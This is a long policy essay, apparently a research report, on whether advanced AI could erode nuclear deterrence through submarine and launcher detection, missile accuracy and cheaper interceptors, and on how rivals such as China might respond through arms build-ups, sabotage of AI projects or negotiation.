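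Better AI could have any of three effects, and how likely each is depends on the kind of weapon. The first is reliable disarming, in which an attacker could count on destroying practically all of its rival's weapons. The second is partial damage limitation, in which the attacker would destroy more weapons than before, but some would still get through. The third is doubt, in which the rival's leaders could no longer be sure their weapons were safe, even if they were.

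### Submarines

Seawater blocks radar and most light, so navies hunt submarines mainly by sound. Modern nuclear submarines are so quiet that they occasionally collide with one another. Stefanick (2025) explains in *Undersea nuclear forces* that countries protect their submarines in different ways. American missile submarines can sail directly from port into tens of millions of square kilometres of ocean, so an enemy would have little idea where to search. Russian and Chinese submarines are easier to detect, and their ports lie close to US allies. They therefore stay in home waters called bastions, where attack submarines, ships, aircraft and mines can threaten any forces hunting them.

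Submarines have failed to stay hidden before. Early Soviet missile submarines were noisy and had to pass between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to get within range of the United States, which had laid listening devices on the seabed there. The Soviet navy later kept its submarines near home, but the United States still found many of them using attack submarines and intercepted communications. A commander of the US Pacific Fleet in the mid-1980s, quoted in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, said "we could do a body count and know exactly where they were". That paper, by Govind Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, makes the most detailed recent case that AI could make such tracking possible again.

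Winter-Levy, on 80,000 Hours, described how AI might help find submarines. A submarine makes some noise, disturbs the local magnetic field and leaves a slight surface wake that radar satellites might detect. Software could combine readings from thousands of sensors and pick out a pattern that human analysts would miss. Underwater drones could then follow the submarine.

Physics limits each of these sensors. Pimpale reports that Chinese researchers developed a magnetic detector in 2017 with a range of six kilometres. A submarine's magnetic field weakens with the cube of distance, so doubling that range takes eight times the sensitivity. At six kilometres, one detector covers about 113 square kilometres, and an attacker would need nearly 90,000 detectors to watch ten million square kilometres of ocean. Laser satellites can find submarines to a depth of about 200 metres, but cannot detect them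 through cloud or ice. Sonar that sends out its own pulses reaches perhaps 50 to 100 kilometres and reveals the searching ship's position.

False alarms also make the search harder. Suppose an attacker divides those ten million square kilometres into 100,000 patches, ten of which contain a submarine, and its system is right about each patch 99 per cent of the time. It will flag the ten submarines and about 1,000 empty patches. AI that cut false alarms tenfold would leave about 100, which aircraft and drones might be able to check. That would help considerably, but the submarines would keep moving during the search. Stefanick adds that no algorithm can avoid the trade-off between missing submarines and raising false alarms, or fully make up for quieter submarines and noisier seas.

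The most recent technical assessment, Sanchez's *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"* (2026), examined quantum sensors, AI, sensors in space and advanced acoustics, and found that only AI processing of passive sonar, which listens without emitting sound, improves detection. Sanchez calls the gain evolutionary and thinks a threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely in the coming decades. An MIT undergraduate thesis, *Assessing Quantum Magnetometry as an Emerging Detection Modality for Strategic Anti-Submarine Warfare*, reaches a similar view of quantum magnetic sensors, because a change in the magnetic field may come from a submarine or from environmental noise. Ocean warming may also be making submarines harder to detect. *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) simulated how sound travels through warming seas and found that detection ranges are shrinking in most of the areas it covered.

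Not everyone agrees. *Transparent Oceans?* (2020), from the Australian National University, warned that keeping submarines hidden may become an "insuperable" task by the 2050s. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, think that several technologies combined could let a state track submarines, mobile launchers and bombers persistently. Part of the disagreement comes from the time frames, since Stefanick expects submarines to stay hidden over "the next 20 years and beyond" and the Australian warning looks somewhat further ahead. AI could make submarines trackable sooner by speeding up research, but it would speed up the building and placing of sensors much less.

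Submarine crews can also respond by moving more slowly and deeper, hiding under ice or releasing decoys that play recordings of a submarine. Stefanick expects new sensors to help the country protecting its submarines more than the one hunting them, because sensors are easier to install and maintain near a navy's own coast. China is already trying this. Graham and Singer, in *China's Burgeoning Undersea Sensor Net Aims to Turn the Ocean Transparent*, describe a five-layer network, from the seabed to space, across the western Pacific. They present it as a threat to American and allied submarines, but it should also make China's bastions safer.

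### Mobile launchers

Russia and China carry some of their long-range missiles on large trucks, which can hide under netting, in tunnels and beneath bridges. In peacetime most of these trucks sit in garrisons at known locations, so they become hard to find only after leaders order them to disperse.

AI is well suited to spotting mobile missile launchers. The United States probably collects more images and signals than its analysts can read, and China parades its launchers through Beijing, which provides pictures for training AI to recognise them. Faster detection would shrink the area an attacker must bombard. A launcher driving at 60 kilometres an hour could be anywhere in an area of about 2,800 square kilometres after half an hour, roughly the interval Pimpale gives between passes of today's radar satellites. After five minutes, the area is only about 80 square kilometres. But the attacker's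 missile may take ten minutes or more to arrive, and the launcher can keep moving during that time, so the attacker must bombard a larger area unless it can correct the missile's aim in flight.

In his 2021 MIT doctoral thesis, *Hide and Seek*, MacDonald simulated satellite constellations and attacks on both a major nuclear power and a lesser one. He found that tracking launchers would require at least 50 radar satellites and cost a few hundred billion dollars, and that cheap countermeasures, some already available, would make the system unlikely to upset nuclear stability. Pimpale rates such systems more highly and thinks the United States could build one now, without AI. He notes that it plans to launch the first satellites of a similar system in 2028.

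Pimpale accepts that the countermeasures are cheap at first. Within weeks or months, a defender could cover remote roads with metal mesh to block radar and cloth to block cameras. The attacker might then put lasers in orbit to detect exhaust fumes leaking through the mesh, and the defender would have to seal and ventilate these tunnels or run its launchers on electricity. The result would resemble the costly shelters that the United States considered for its MX missile in the 1980s and abandoned. The defender's missiles might survive, but it would have lost the cheap mobility that made the trucks attractive.

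The two analysts disagree less about the technology than about who would move first. If the defender covers its roads in time, MacDonald is probably right, but a government that doesn't know its launchers are visible has no reason to do so.

### Silos and missile accuracy

Missiles in silos are protected by hardened concrete rather than concealment, so an attacker needs almost a direct hit to destroy one. Lieber and Press, who defended counterforce in 2009, argued in 2017 that better accuracy and sensing were making nuclear forces easier to destroy. According to their figures, as reported by Pimpale, many countries already had short- and medium-range missiles with a typical miss distance of 50 metres, meaning that half would land at least that close. At that accuracy, a five-kiloton warhead, a third as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, could destroy a hardened silo. At 10 to 15 metres, 0.3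 kilotons would be enough. Accuracy matters this much because the distance at which a blast is lethal grows only with the cube root of its power, so halving the miss distance lets a warhead one-eighth as powerful destroy the same target.

Smaller warheads would kill fewer civilians. In a 1986 simulation of attacks on American silos with half-megaton warheads, blast killed 100,000 to 200,000 people and fallout killed between 2.2 and 14.9 million. Pimpale thinks accurate low-yield weapons could reduce the toll to tens of thousands, which might weaken leaders' moral reluctance to strike. He expects AI to help with guidance software, though missiles were becoming more accurate long before modern AI. No intercontinental missile was accurate to within 50 metres when Lieber and Press wrote. A leader who expected to kill fewer people would still face retaliation from whatever weapons survived.

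The defender's quickest response is to launch on warning. To prevent this, an attacker would have to hit the silos before leaders could react. Pimpale estimates that submarine-launched missiles on low flight paths could cover 2,000 kilometres in ten minutes, while a country's leaders would need at least 15 to assess the warning and order a launch. The defender could also dig more silos than it has missiles, so that the attacker would have to hit them all.

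### Command and control

An attacker might instead try to stop launch orders from reaching the weapons. US nuclear command and control consists of more than 150 systems, including warning satellites, radars, command posts and radio links. Some countries have bunkers about 700 metres underground. AI would make little difference to an attack on these because the difficulty is destroying them rather than finding them. Winter-Levy and Lalwani think cyber operations are the most plausible way for AI to matter, and the hardest to assess.

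Nuclear networks run much old software, and AI is good at finding flaws in software. Isolating a network from the internet helps, but the Stuxnet virus, which damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, reached isolated computers. But even Pimpale expects such attacks to delay retaliation rather than prevent it. He guesses that a strike on national leaders might gain an attacker ten minutes, and he doubts that anyone could cut off silos linked by many buried cables. Ten minutes would still help an attacker whose other weapons were already on their way.

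An attacker's malware usually needs long-term access to a network, which gives the defender time to find it, fix the flaw and perhaps conclude that an attack is coming. The attacker also can't test the malware on the real target. Some countries have also arranged to retaliate even if they lose their leaders. British submarines carry letters from the prime minister to be opened if the country has been destroyed, and the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to start a retaliatory launch.

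### Pimpale's argument from cost

In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) mainly argues that a disarming strike has always been physically possible but too expensive, and that AI could lower the cost. He uses the cost-exchange ratio, which is how much one side must spend to cancel a weapon the other side adds. He concedes that no single invention will expose a nuclear arsenal.

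| Illustrative case | Price of a missile | Price of an interceptor | Spending needed to stop $1 worth of missiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $1 million | $10 million | $10 |
| AI makes interceptors 100 times cheaper | $1 million | $100,000 | 10 cents |
| AI makes interceptors 10 times cheaper | $1 million | $1 million | $1 |

The first two rows come from Pimpale. At today's prices, a state can't afford to shoot down a large arsenal, because its rival can add missiles for a tenth of the cost of stopping them. If AI cuts the leader's costs but not the rival's, the leader can add interceptors faster than the rival can add missiles.

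The third row applies his own forecast that AI could cut the cost of military hardware by about a factor of ten by the mid-2030s. The two sides would then break even if one interceptor were enough for each missile. Decoys, or several warheads on a missile, would shift the advantage back to the rival.

Even a tenfold cut is ambitious. Pimpale finds from the accounts of two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, that research and development takes 28 to 48 per cent of their spending, office functions such as finance and legal work take 21 to 22 per cent, and production takes the remaining 31 to 51 per cent. If AI did all the research and office work for nothing, costs would fall to between a third and a half of what they are now. The rest of the tenfold cut would have to come from welding, assembly, materials and parts.

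Pimpale answers that the parts are expensive for the same reason the rockets are. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is facing, can cost over $100,000 although its components may cost only a few thousand. Most of the price covers design and testing, spread over few units. This is a fair point, and savings could therefore build up along the supply chain, but testing still takes physical equipment and time. Pimpale names mass production as the biggest uncertainty, since much manufacturing knowledge has never been written down for an AI system to learn from.

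In his interceptor estimates, the cost of the silo limits the total savings. He expects the price of an American long-range interceptor to fall from $70 million to about $3 million. But each one also needs a silo that costs about $21 million, and he doesn't expect AI to make digging and concrete much cheaper. The combined cost therefore falls less than fourfold, from $91 million to $24 million, unless several interceptors share a launch site.

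Pimpale estimates that 100,000 interceptors in orbit could stop a salvo of ten missiles from one place and would cost about $20 billion, half for launches and half for the interceptors. He assumes that launches cost $100 a kilogram, compared with about $1,600 now, and that each interceptor costs $100,000. His total is more defensible than these assumptions. The Congressional Budget Office priced the satellites in its Golden Dome design at $22 million each, but the design needed only 780 satellites per missile, while Pimpale allows 10,000. If AI made the budget office's satellites ten times cheaper, enough of them to stop ten missiles would cost about $17 billion.

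The total covers only ten missiles, however. On Pimpale's figures, each additional missile in the salvo requires another $2 billion of interceptors. Even if that missile cost the rival $100 million, the leader would be spending twenty times as much to counter it. A single submarine missed by a first strike could fire ten to twenty missiles, about one a minute. The orbiting layer therefore makes sense only after a first strike has destroyed almost all of the rival's arsenal, and Pimpale agrees that stopping an intact arsenal remains implausible.

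In *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, Stein, Lewis and Lair (2026) estimate that such constellations would initially cost tens to hundreds of billions of dollars, not counting replacements, and say that effective countermeasures are readily available to Russia and China.

Pimpale thinks a state with a sufficient AI lead could develop a disarming capability in two to five years. Recent military satellite programmes suggest it would take close to five years, or longer. The Cipher Brief's *Inside the $35 Billion Plan to Track Hypersonic Missiles from Space* quotes a February 2025 finding by US government auditors that the Pentagon had run into delays with the laser links for a large new satellite constellation and had not fully shown that they work in space.

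The lead would also have to last. Pimpale puts the current American lead over China at about seven months. If it stayed that short, China could use equally good AI to cut the cost of its own missiles and decoys well before the United States had finished building. He expects leads to widen as AI speeds up its own development and governments guard its secrets more closely. They may, but if they don't, his argument fails, because it requires one side's costs to fall while the other's stay the same.

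### An attack that nobody can rehearse

In Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that AI is unlikely to give any state high confidence that it could disarm a well-prepared nuclear rival. He objects that debates about advanced AI often assume the technology can do anything the laws of physics allow, which would make every defence inadequate. He prefers to ask what advanced AI would still struggle to do.

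A disarming strike is a single event with thousands of steps, and no state can practise it on the real target. If an attacker must destroy 50 targets, the outcomes are independent, and it has a 95 per cent chance against each, its chance of destroying all 50 is about 8 per cent. That rises to 61 per cent if its chance against each is 99 per cent, and to 95 per cent if it is 99.9 per cent. But to be reasonably confident of 99.9 per cent reliability, engineers would need about 3,000 trials without a failure, and no navy can practise sinking missile submarines that many times. Failures may also be linked, because one software error could mislead every sensor at once.

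Fearon accepts that AI might improve computer simulations of disarming strikes, but argues that it would be very hard to know whether it had. A defender of Pimpale might point out that the United States has kept its nuclear warheads in service since 1992 without test explosions, partly by modelling them. But those models draw on data from more than a thousand earlier explosions, and nobody has comparable data on disarming strikes.

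He also argues that defenders can randomize. If a commander chooses a patrol route by tossing a coin in private, no amount of intelligence can predict the choice, because the information doesn't exist until the coin lands. An attacker can still look for the submarine after it sails, so randomizing prevents prediction but not direct detection by a sensor.

Fearon also notes that a state need not deliver nuclear weapons by missile. A rival worried about a perfect missile defense could build underwater drones, as Russia has with its Poseidon torpedo, or hide small bombs in the attacker's country in advance. Missile submarines could also patrol large lakes such as Superior or Baikal, out of reach of enemy navies. These options support his claim that a determined state can keep some ability to retaliate, but some are alarming. For example, the discovery of a smuggled bomb could start the war it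 was meant to prevent.

Fearon reports that Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, goes further. Geist argues that a disarming strike requires sensor fusion, which means combining many sensors' readings into one reliable picture, and that this may be beyond any computer because the number of possible combinations grows extremely fast. If three sensors each report ten objects, there are about 13 trillion ways to match up the reports. If decoys double the number of objects, the count rises to about 6 followed by 36 zeros.

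The computational half of Geist's argument is not decisive, because tracking software does not have to check every combination. Hardness results in computer science usually concern finding exact answers in the worst case, and many depend on unproved assumptions about what algorithms can do. An attacker might manage with a good approximation. Winter-Levy cites Geist with respect but doubts he would go quite so far himself. The other half of Geist's argument is stronger, because no computer can recover information that its sensors never collected, and defenders can use AI to improve their deceptions.

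### Windows of vulnerability

Fearon assumes that a threatened state has prepared its forces properly. Winter-Levy and Lalwani share much of his scepticism but pay more attention to timing. They note that Russia, China and the United States protect their weapons in several different ways, so an attacker must defeat all of these at once. Many of the remedies are low-tech, such as driving launchers faster, and don't require AI as good as the attacker's. But states sometimes adapt slowly. Soviet submarines were easier to track for a time partly because the Soviet Union was slow to make them quieter and change how it used them.

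A "window of vulnerability" opens when one side's technology improves faster than the other can respond. A very rapid jump in AI would make such windows more likely. Militaries would still need time to adopt the technology, and Winter-Levy expects constraints on adoption to outlast many of the technical ones.

The length of a window of vulnerability depends on the weapon. A state can cover roads with mesh in months, while an attacker needs years to put up a satellite constellation, so a watchful defender should be ready in time. Submarines are a harder case because Pimpale estimates that a state with a large AI lead could build the sensors to detect them in two to four years, while new submarines would take at least five to seven, even with excellent AI design tools. Until then, the defender would have to rely on changing patrols, adding decoys and attacking the sensors.

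Other governments can see a state launch thousands of satellites or lay sensors across an ocean, but they cannot see it improve its software. Pimpale suggests that a state might covertly adapt a civilian satellite network to find submarines. Whether or not this would work, a rival that takes the idea seriously has reason to suspect every large civilian satellite network.

### Disarming, limiting damage and causing doubt

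Together, the studies suggest that, for at least the next decade, a strike is very unlikely to reliably disarm Russia, China or the United States. Submarines are the main obstacle, and even an attacker who found them all could not rehearse the strike. A country with a small arsenal and few ways of delivering it, such as North Korea, has less protection.

Partial damage limitation is much more plausible. Suppose a rival has 40 warheads in silos, 40 on mobile launchers and 20 on submarines at sea. An attacker can destroy 36 in silos, ten on launchers and none at sea, which leaves 54. If AI helps the attacker find most of the launchers, it can destroy 32 of the warheads on them instead of ten. That leaves 32 warheads, 20 of them on submarines.

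The attacker still couldn't strike without risking many of its cities. But the rival has lost about two-fifths of the retaliation it could deliver, and one more discovery, this time at sea, would remove most of the rest. That loss is enough to make the protector's tasks conflict. If the protector advertises the improvement to encourage its allies, it confirms the rival's fears. If it keeps the improvement secret, the allies gain no confidence from it, and the rival may learn of it anyway.

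It takes even less to make a rival doubt that its hidden forces are safe, because its planners will act on much weaker evidence than a president would need before ordering a strike. Karl Mueller, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues, argues more generally that stability depends more on what leaders believe about advanced AI than on what it can do.

Allies would gain little from a capability that their protector doesn't trust. The rival would still be harder to reassure, because inspectors can't count software the way they counted missiles under the INF Treaty.

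## How rivals respond when they fear losing their deterrent

A government that doubts its nuclear weapons would survive an attack is unlikely to wait for proof before responding. It has six main options, which it can combine.

| Response | How soon it helps | Effect in a crisis | Effect over the following years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build more warheads | Years | Calmer, if the new weapons are hard to destroy | The other side may build more too |
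| Raise the alert level or plan to launch on warning | Days, if the sensors already exist | More dangerous, because a false alarm could start a war | Less pressure to build |
| Deploy new delivery systems | Years | Depends on the weapon: a slow torpedo is little use for a surprise attack, a fast missile is ideal | Competition in weapons that no treaty limits |
| Sabotage the leader's AI projects | Weeks or months | More dangerous, if the victim takes it for the start of a larger attack | The projects become more secret |
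| Attack those projects openly | Days | Starts a war, perhaps a limited one | The victim probably rebuilds under military guard |
| Negotiate | Years | Calmer, if each side can check on the other | Slower competition |

The quickest responses are also the most dangerous. A rival that slowly loses confidence in its deterrent has time to build up its forces and negotiate, but if a sudden advance in AI destroys that confidence within months, it may only be able to put its forces on alert or resort to sabotage.

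Stability depends on the type of weapons a rival builds as well as the number. In 1990 Washington and Moscow issued a joint statement that *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) calls the only formal agreement on strategic stability. The two governments said they would remove incentives for a first strike by giving priority to "highly survivable systems". By that standard, a state that responds to an American advance makes both countries safer if it hides its launchers better, but not if it puts the same number of missiles in fixed silos and plans to fire them on warning.

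### China's growing arsenal

China is the main case, because it is enlarging its arsenal quickly and competing with the United States in AI. In its annual reports on the Chinese military, the Pentagon estimated China's stockpile in the low 200s of warheads in 2020 and above 600 in 2024, and it expects more than 1,000 by 2030. The often-quoted figure of 1,500 by 2035 comes from the 2022 report, which assumed that China would keep building at the same pace. It may not, since the report published in December 2025 found that production had slowed. These are one government's estimates, but independent researchers also found new missile silo fields on commercial satellite images in 2021.

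Suppose an American first strike could destroy 90 per cent of China's 600 warheads, leaving 60. If better sensors raised the share destroyed to 96 per cent, only 24 would survive. China would then need 1,500 warheads for 60 to survive, which means building 900 more, or about 80 a year for 11 years.

China has dug about 300 new missile silos, and the Pentagon thinks China had put missiles in only about 100 of them by 2025. An attacker who could not tell which were full would have to hit them all. At two warheads each, that would take 600, nearly two-fifths of the 1,550 deployed warheads that New START allowed the United States. With some Russian help, China is also building the satellites and radars it would need to launch on warning. Its officials still promise never to use nuclear weapons first. Launching on warning would arguably keep that promise, since the enemy would already have fired,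 but only if the warning was correct.

Chinese specialists worried about American counterforce and missile defence long before this expansion. Drawing on interviews and Chinese writings, Fiona Cunningham and Taylor Fravel reported in 2015 that Chinese strategists saw missile defences and accurate conventional missiles as threats to China's ability to retaliate. A conventional strike on China's nuclear forces would be especially hard to answer, because its no-first-use pledge might rule out a nuclear reply. In 2020 the Chinese scholar Wu Riqiang modelled an American first strike and concluded that Chinese retaliation was far from assured. He thought China's deterrent depended largely on American uncertainty about whether a strike would destroy all of China's nuclear weapons.

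If Wu is right, China's deterrent relies on American uncertainty, and AI could weaken it without locating a single missile. An American system would reduce that uncertainty if it made a president more confident, even wrongly, of finding all of China's nuclear weapons. Chinese strategists also write of "asymmetric strategic stability", which Katzke and Futerman explain as a balance that depends on both powers remaining vulnerable. It does not require equal numbers of weapons, so if China wanted only this balance, it would have no reason to match the American arsenal.

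China's build-up has at least three other possible explanations. The first is status. Tong Zhao, a Chinese scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, argued in 2024 that Xi Jinping sees a larger arsenal as a way to make Western governments accept China's rise, and that the expansion does not follow from a worked-out military plan. The parade in Beijing in September 2025, where China showed land-based, sea-based and air-launched nuclear weapons together for the first time, fits this reading. The second is Taiwan, because an American president might hesitate to defend the island against a country with 1,000 warheads. The third is the armed forces' own interests. China made its missile force a full military service at the end of 2015, and such services tend to want more missiles. Some of the money was apparently wasted, since American intelligence assessments reported in 2024 found that corruption had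 left some silos with lids that did not work properly.

Chinese leaders have not published their reasons, and the same silo could serve all these purposes, so it is impossible to say how much of the growth is a response to American counterforce. Probably very little of it is a response to AI. Construction of the silos was well under way by 2021, more than a year before the release of ChatGPT made general AI systems a major concern for governments. Automated analysis of satellite images may have added to Chinese worries about mobile launchers, but it was one worry among many. AI could matter more to a later decision, such as whether to stop at 1,000 warheads.

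### Why AI is hard to reassure about

It is not obvious how an American president could convince Beijing that the United States would not use AI to hunt Chinese missiles. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out that AI, unlike planes or missiles, "escapes easy counting", and that existing tests of AI capabilities are imprecise and often miss what they are meant to measure. Two governments could look at the same evidence and each conclude that it would win a war.

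Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, political scientists who contributed a chapter to Kreps and colleagues, explain why limits on AI are hard to verify by comparing AI with nuclear technology. An inspector can visit a nuclear power plant without learning much about the country's military or the rest of its economy, because the nuclear industry is small and separate. An inspector who wanted to know whether an AI model had military uses might need to see its algorithms, its training data and how the armed forces deploy it. This would reveal commercial secrets and military weaknesses that a rival could exploit. A less thorough inspection would prove nothing, because the civilian and military versions look nearly the same. Vaynman and Volpe call this the "dead zone" for arms control, in which governments compete even when both would gain from a limit.

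Private ownership of AI does little to reassure rivals. AlphaGo, the program that Google's subsidiary DeepMind built to play the board game Go, had no military purpose. Yet *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites research showing that Chinese military researchers consistently treated DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American state power.

Vaynman and Volpe propose that governments keep military uses of AI recognizable, and think it is a mistake to try to limit AI itself. They cite rockets as a precedent. In the early 1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union deployed long-range missiles and space launchers in much the same way. By the 1970s they had put the missiles in remote underground silos and kept the space launchers above ground, which made the two easy to tell apart, though neither government did this for the sake of arms control. Armed forces could similarly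 distinguish their AI from civilian AI, for example by running it on distinct hardware and isolated networks or by building in technical markers that outsiders could check.

They expect a small group of leading states and companies, which they call a cartel, to set such standards more easily than a universal treaty could. Companies might join because governments would pay more for compliant products, exclude firms that stayed out, and help with the costs. The states would learn more about each other's weapons.

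The cartel would solve only part of the nuclear stability problem. Chinese planners need to know whether a piece of American software can find one submarine in ten or nine in ten, but a marker could show only that the software was military. The system's owner might not want to mark it at all, since the ability to track submarines is more valuable when secret. America's allies might also object to Washington and Beijing setting the rules for weapons that would defend Tokyo or Warsaw, though including allied governments and companies in the cartel would weaken this objection.

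Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful about verification. They argue that a project to build superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field, would stand out from ordinary civilian AI and would not be integrated into the rest of the economy. Other governments could watch its energy use, supply chains and researchers' movements. The two pairs of writers are partly discussing different things. A government might well notice a giant training project, but it would find it much harder to learn what the armed forces did with the result. It would never notice a modest program that matches sonar recordings. Rendall and colleagues add that, in the long run, better algorithms will probably let developers reach the same ability with more ordinary hardware.

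In her chapter of Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that the dangerous time is the long period before advanced AI arrives, when governments have to guess what their rivals can do, so a faster and more open race might be safer. But a fast race is unlikely to be open, since the leader has more to lose by showing its work. Miles Brundage, another contributor, warns that a state may feel it has to strike first if it thinks a rival is close to neutralizing its deterrent.

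### Sabotage and preventive attack

People who want the United States to race to superintelligence usually assume that the first country to build it would gain a decisive military advantage, including an escape from nuclear retaliation, and that governments know this. Katzke and Futerman argue that these assumptions undermine the case for racing, because they give Chinese leaders a strong reason to stop an American project while their own deterrent still works. China might try a cyberattack or a limited conventional strike. This would be very risky, but its leaders could hope that Washington would not respond with nuclear weapons, whereas they would expect no restraint once the United States had superintelligence.

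The United States could avoid this danger in three ways, but Katzke and Futerman find a problem with each. China might not understand what was at stake, but then it would not be racing, and the United States would have no need to race either. The United States might keep the project secret, but the scale of the work makes that unlikely. Or China might hold back because it expected to win, but then the race would be so close that neither side had time to make its systems safe. Chinese spying makes matters worse for the United States. If it succeeds, the American lead disappears, and if it fails, China has more reason to attack.

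In an illustrative model of the race, both countries are better off holding back, provided each trusts the other to do the same. Mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state and a race is worth 1 to each. A state that races alone gets 2, and one that holds back alone gets 0. If p is the chance that the other side holds back, holding back is worth 10p and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), so holding back is better whenever p is above one in nine. But this result depends heavily on the value of racing alone. If a government thinks the dominance it would gain is worth 9, it should hold back only if it is at least 50 per cent sure its rival will. If it thinks dominance is worth more than 10, it will race whatever it expects its rival to do.

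In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a strategy based on the threat of sabotage, which they called "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, by analogy with mutual assured destruction. Each great power would refrain from trying to dominate the others through AI because it would know that its rivals would sabotage the attempt. They could do this in ways ranging from corrupting a training run, the long computation that produces a model, to bombing data centres. The three writers think this form of deterrence already exists and that governments should strengthen it.

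In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, estimates a roughly 70 per cent chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone has superintelligence. If China does expect this, he puts the chance that it will delay American development by at least six months at 60 per cent. If China does cause such a delay, he sees a 60 per cent chance that the United States will back down instead of risking a world war. The chance of all three is therefore about 25 per cent. These figures are his own judgements, and lowering the first to 30 per cent would reduce the combined chance to about 11 per cent.

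There are good reasons to lower that first figure, at least for now. Michael Mazarr, a RAND analyst, writes that most reports on official Chinese thinking find no expectation of an approaching moment of "profound strategic disadvantage". In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he writes that Chinese experts see a gradual competition in which using AI matters as much as having the best model. Rendall and colleagues also see little sign that China is racing towards superintelligence, and note that American companies with an interest in the matter have done much to promote the idea that it is. They add that the United States has not consistently acted as if it were in a race either, since it has allowed some sales of advanced chips to China.

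Mazarr has further objections to MAIM. Without nuclear weapons, neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory. Neither would know when to strike, because AI improves in many small steps and no single one marks the point of danger. He also thinks the comparison with nuclear deterrence is backwards, because mutual assured destruction kept the peace by leaving neither side able to gain from striking first, while MAIM requires both to stay ready to strike first on ambiguous evidence. Delaney replies that vague thresholds can still deter. Russian pilots, for example, are deterred even though they cannot be sure what would make a NATO country shoot them down. That works as long as the Russians can see roughly how far they have gone, which is harder with software.

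Past cases also give reason for caution about predictions of preventive war. In 1963 and 1964, American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme before it could produce a bomb, but decided against it even though China could not strike the United States. Israel has since bombed reactors in Iraq and Syria, and in 2025 Israel and the United States attacked nuclear sites in Iran, but none of the countries attacked had nuclear weapons. The United States and China both have them, and Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either going to war over a rival's apparently harmless computing. They think this could change if one side's AI systems were visibly improving themselves very quickly, and they compare that situation to the Cuban missile crisis, when the United States risked nuclear war to avoid a worse strategic position.

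A smaller attack is more likely than a war between great powers. Karl Mueller notes in Kreps and colleagues that such wars are the easiest to deter because the consequences are so plain, but that a government might expect to get away with a covert cyberattack or a fire at a power station. Victims may not know whom to blame. If a data centre also supported military networks, its operators might wonder whether the attack was the start of a larger one. Such a mistake would be especially dangerous during a crisis over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

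American officials might take comparable risks to stay ahead. In the exercise behind RAND's *Infinite Potential*, participants debated how American security could suffer if China reached advanced AI before an American firm did. Those who thought the first country would gain a lasting advantage were more willing to consider helping American AI at the expense of stability between the two powers. The belief that AI will bring a decisive advantage therefore encourages both sides to take risks, even if the belief is wrong.

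### What the proposed remedies would cost

Patell and Guest make the most detailed proposal for reassuring a rival about advanced AI. They propose that the United States decide not to threaten another country's survival, even if American AI would make that easy. They do not ask it to stop developing AI. They identify two obstacles to making such a promise believable. An American government with overwhelming power might no longer care about consequences that restrain it today, and a future government might have different aims.

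These obstacles defeat many familiar signals. In ordinary diplomacy, a state can show good faith by paying a price that a hostile state would refuse to pay. But a state that secretly planned to dominate its rivals would gain even more than an honest one from keeping them calm, so it would gladly pay the same price. Public promises are not much better, since voters may not punish a president for breaking one to an adversary. Patell and Guest therefore recommend a combination of modest measures, which include:

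- regular talks between officials
- appointing people with a record of respecting other countries' sovereignty
- writing respect for sovereignty into the documents that specify how American AI models should behave
- giving Congress more oversight of secret weapons programmes and of decisions to use force

They think the combination could work if rivals are unsure what American AI can do and what Washington intends, because it would only have to make the danger seem tolerable.

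Most of these measures would weaken deterrence only slightly, because the United States can defend Japan without threatening China's survival. The exceptions are limits on striking first, such as the formal policy against first strikes and the promise to use AI-derived weapons only in response to aggression that Patell and Guest suggest. Allies already find a promise never to use nuclear weapons first unacceptable, and they might see these limits as another step in the same direction. A rule requiring the president to consult Congress before using force against another country would ease allies' fear of entrapment, but it would increase their fear of abandonment if it also delayed help after an attack on them. The effect would depend largely on whether the law counted an attack on an ally as aggression.

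Patell and Guest's more speculative ideas would require the United States to give up more. In one, it would keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy the chips if Washington broke its word. This would make the promise somewhat more credible, but in a war over Taiwan, China could press the host to cut off the chips just when American forces needed them. Allies would be right to worry about that. Patell and Guest accept that the United States is very unlikely to agree to anything like this today.

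They also discuss "active shields", weapons with built-in limits that allow them to fire only in response to an attack. Such limits would not be enough to make missile defence reassuring to a rival that fears its retaliation will fail. An interceptor already fires only at incoming missiles, yet it is most useful to a state that has just destroyed most of its rival's arsenal.

Mazarr proposes that Washington and Beijing formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and that each still make itself hard to attack. He recommends that the United States disperse and protect its data centres, strengthen the defence of critical networks, improve its intelligence on Chinese AI and keep investing so that it never falls far behind. A promise not to bomb Chinese laboratories would not weaken the defence of allies, who have never relied on such a threat. Continued US investment would assure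 allies but might worry China, which cannot easily tell whether the United States is trying to keep up or race ahead. The plan also depends on Mazarr's forecast that AI will advance gradually and unevenly. A sudden leap by either country would immediately strain the promises.

Mueller groups the ways of preventing attacks on AI projects into three approaches, and each has a different effect on allies.

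"Protect and preempt" means making an attack fail, either by hiding, hardening or duplicating targets or by destroying the attacker's capabilities first. A buried data centre doesn't threaten a rival's missiles, but the defender has to pay for it in advance, and an enemy can look for targets left unprotected. Striking first would make it impossible to reassure the rival.

"Threaten and respond" means promising retaliation with forces that the United States already has. It is weakest against attacks that no one can trace. It also gives the United States one more reason to go to war, so Japan might end up hosting the bases for a conflict that began with sabotage in Virginia.

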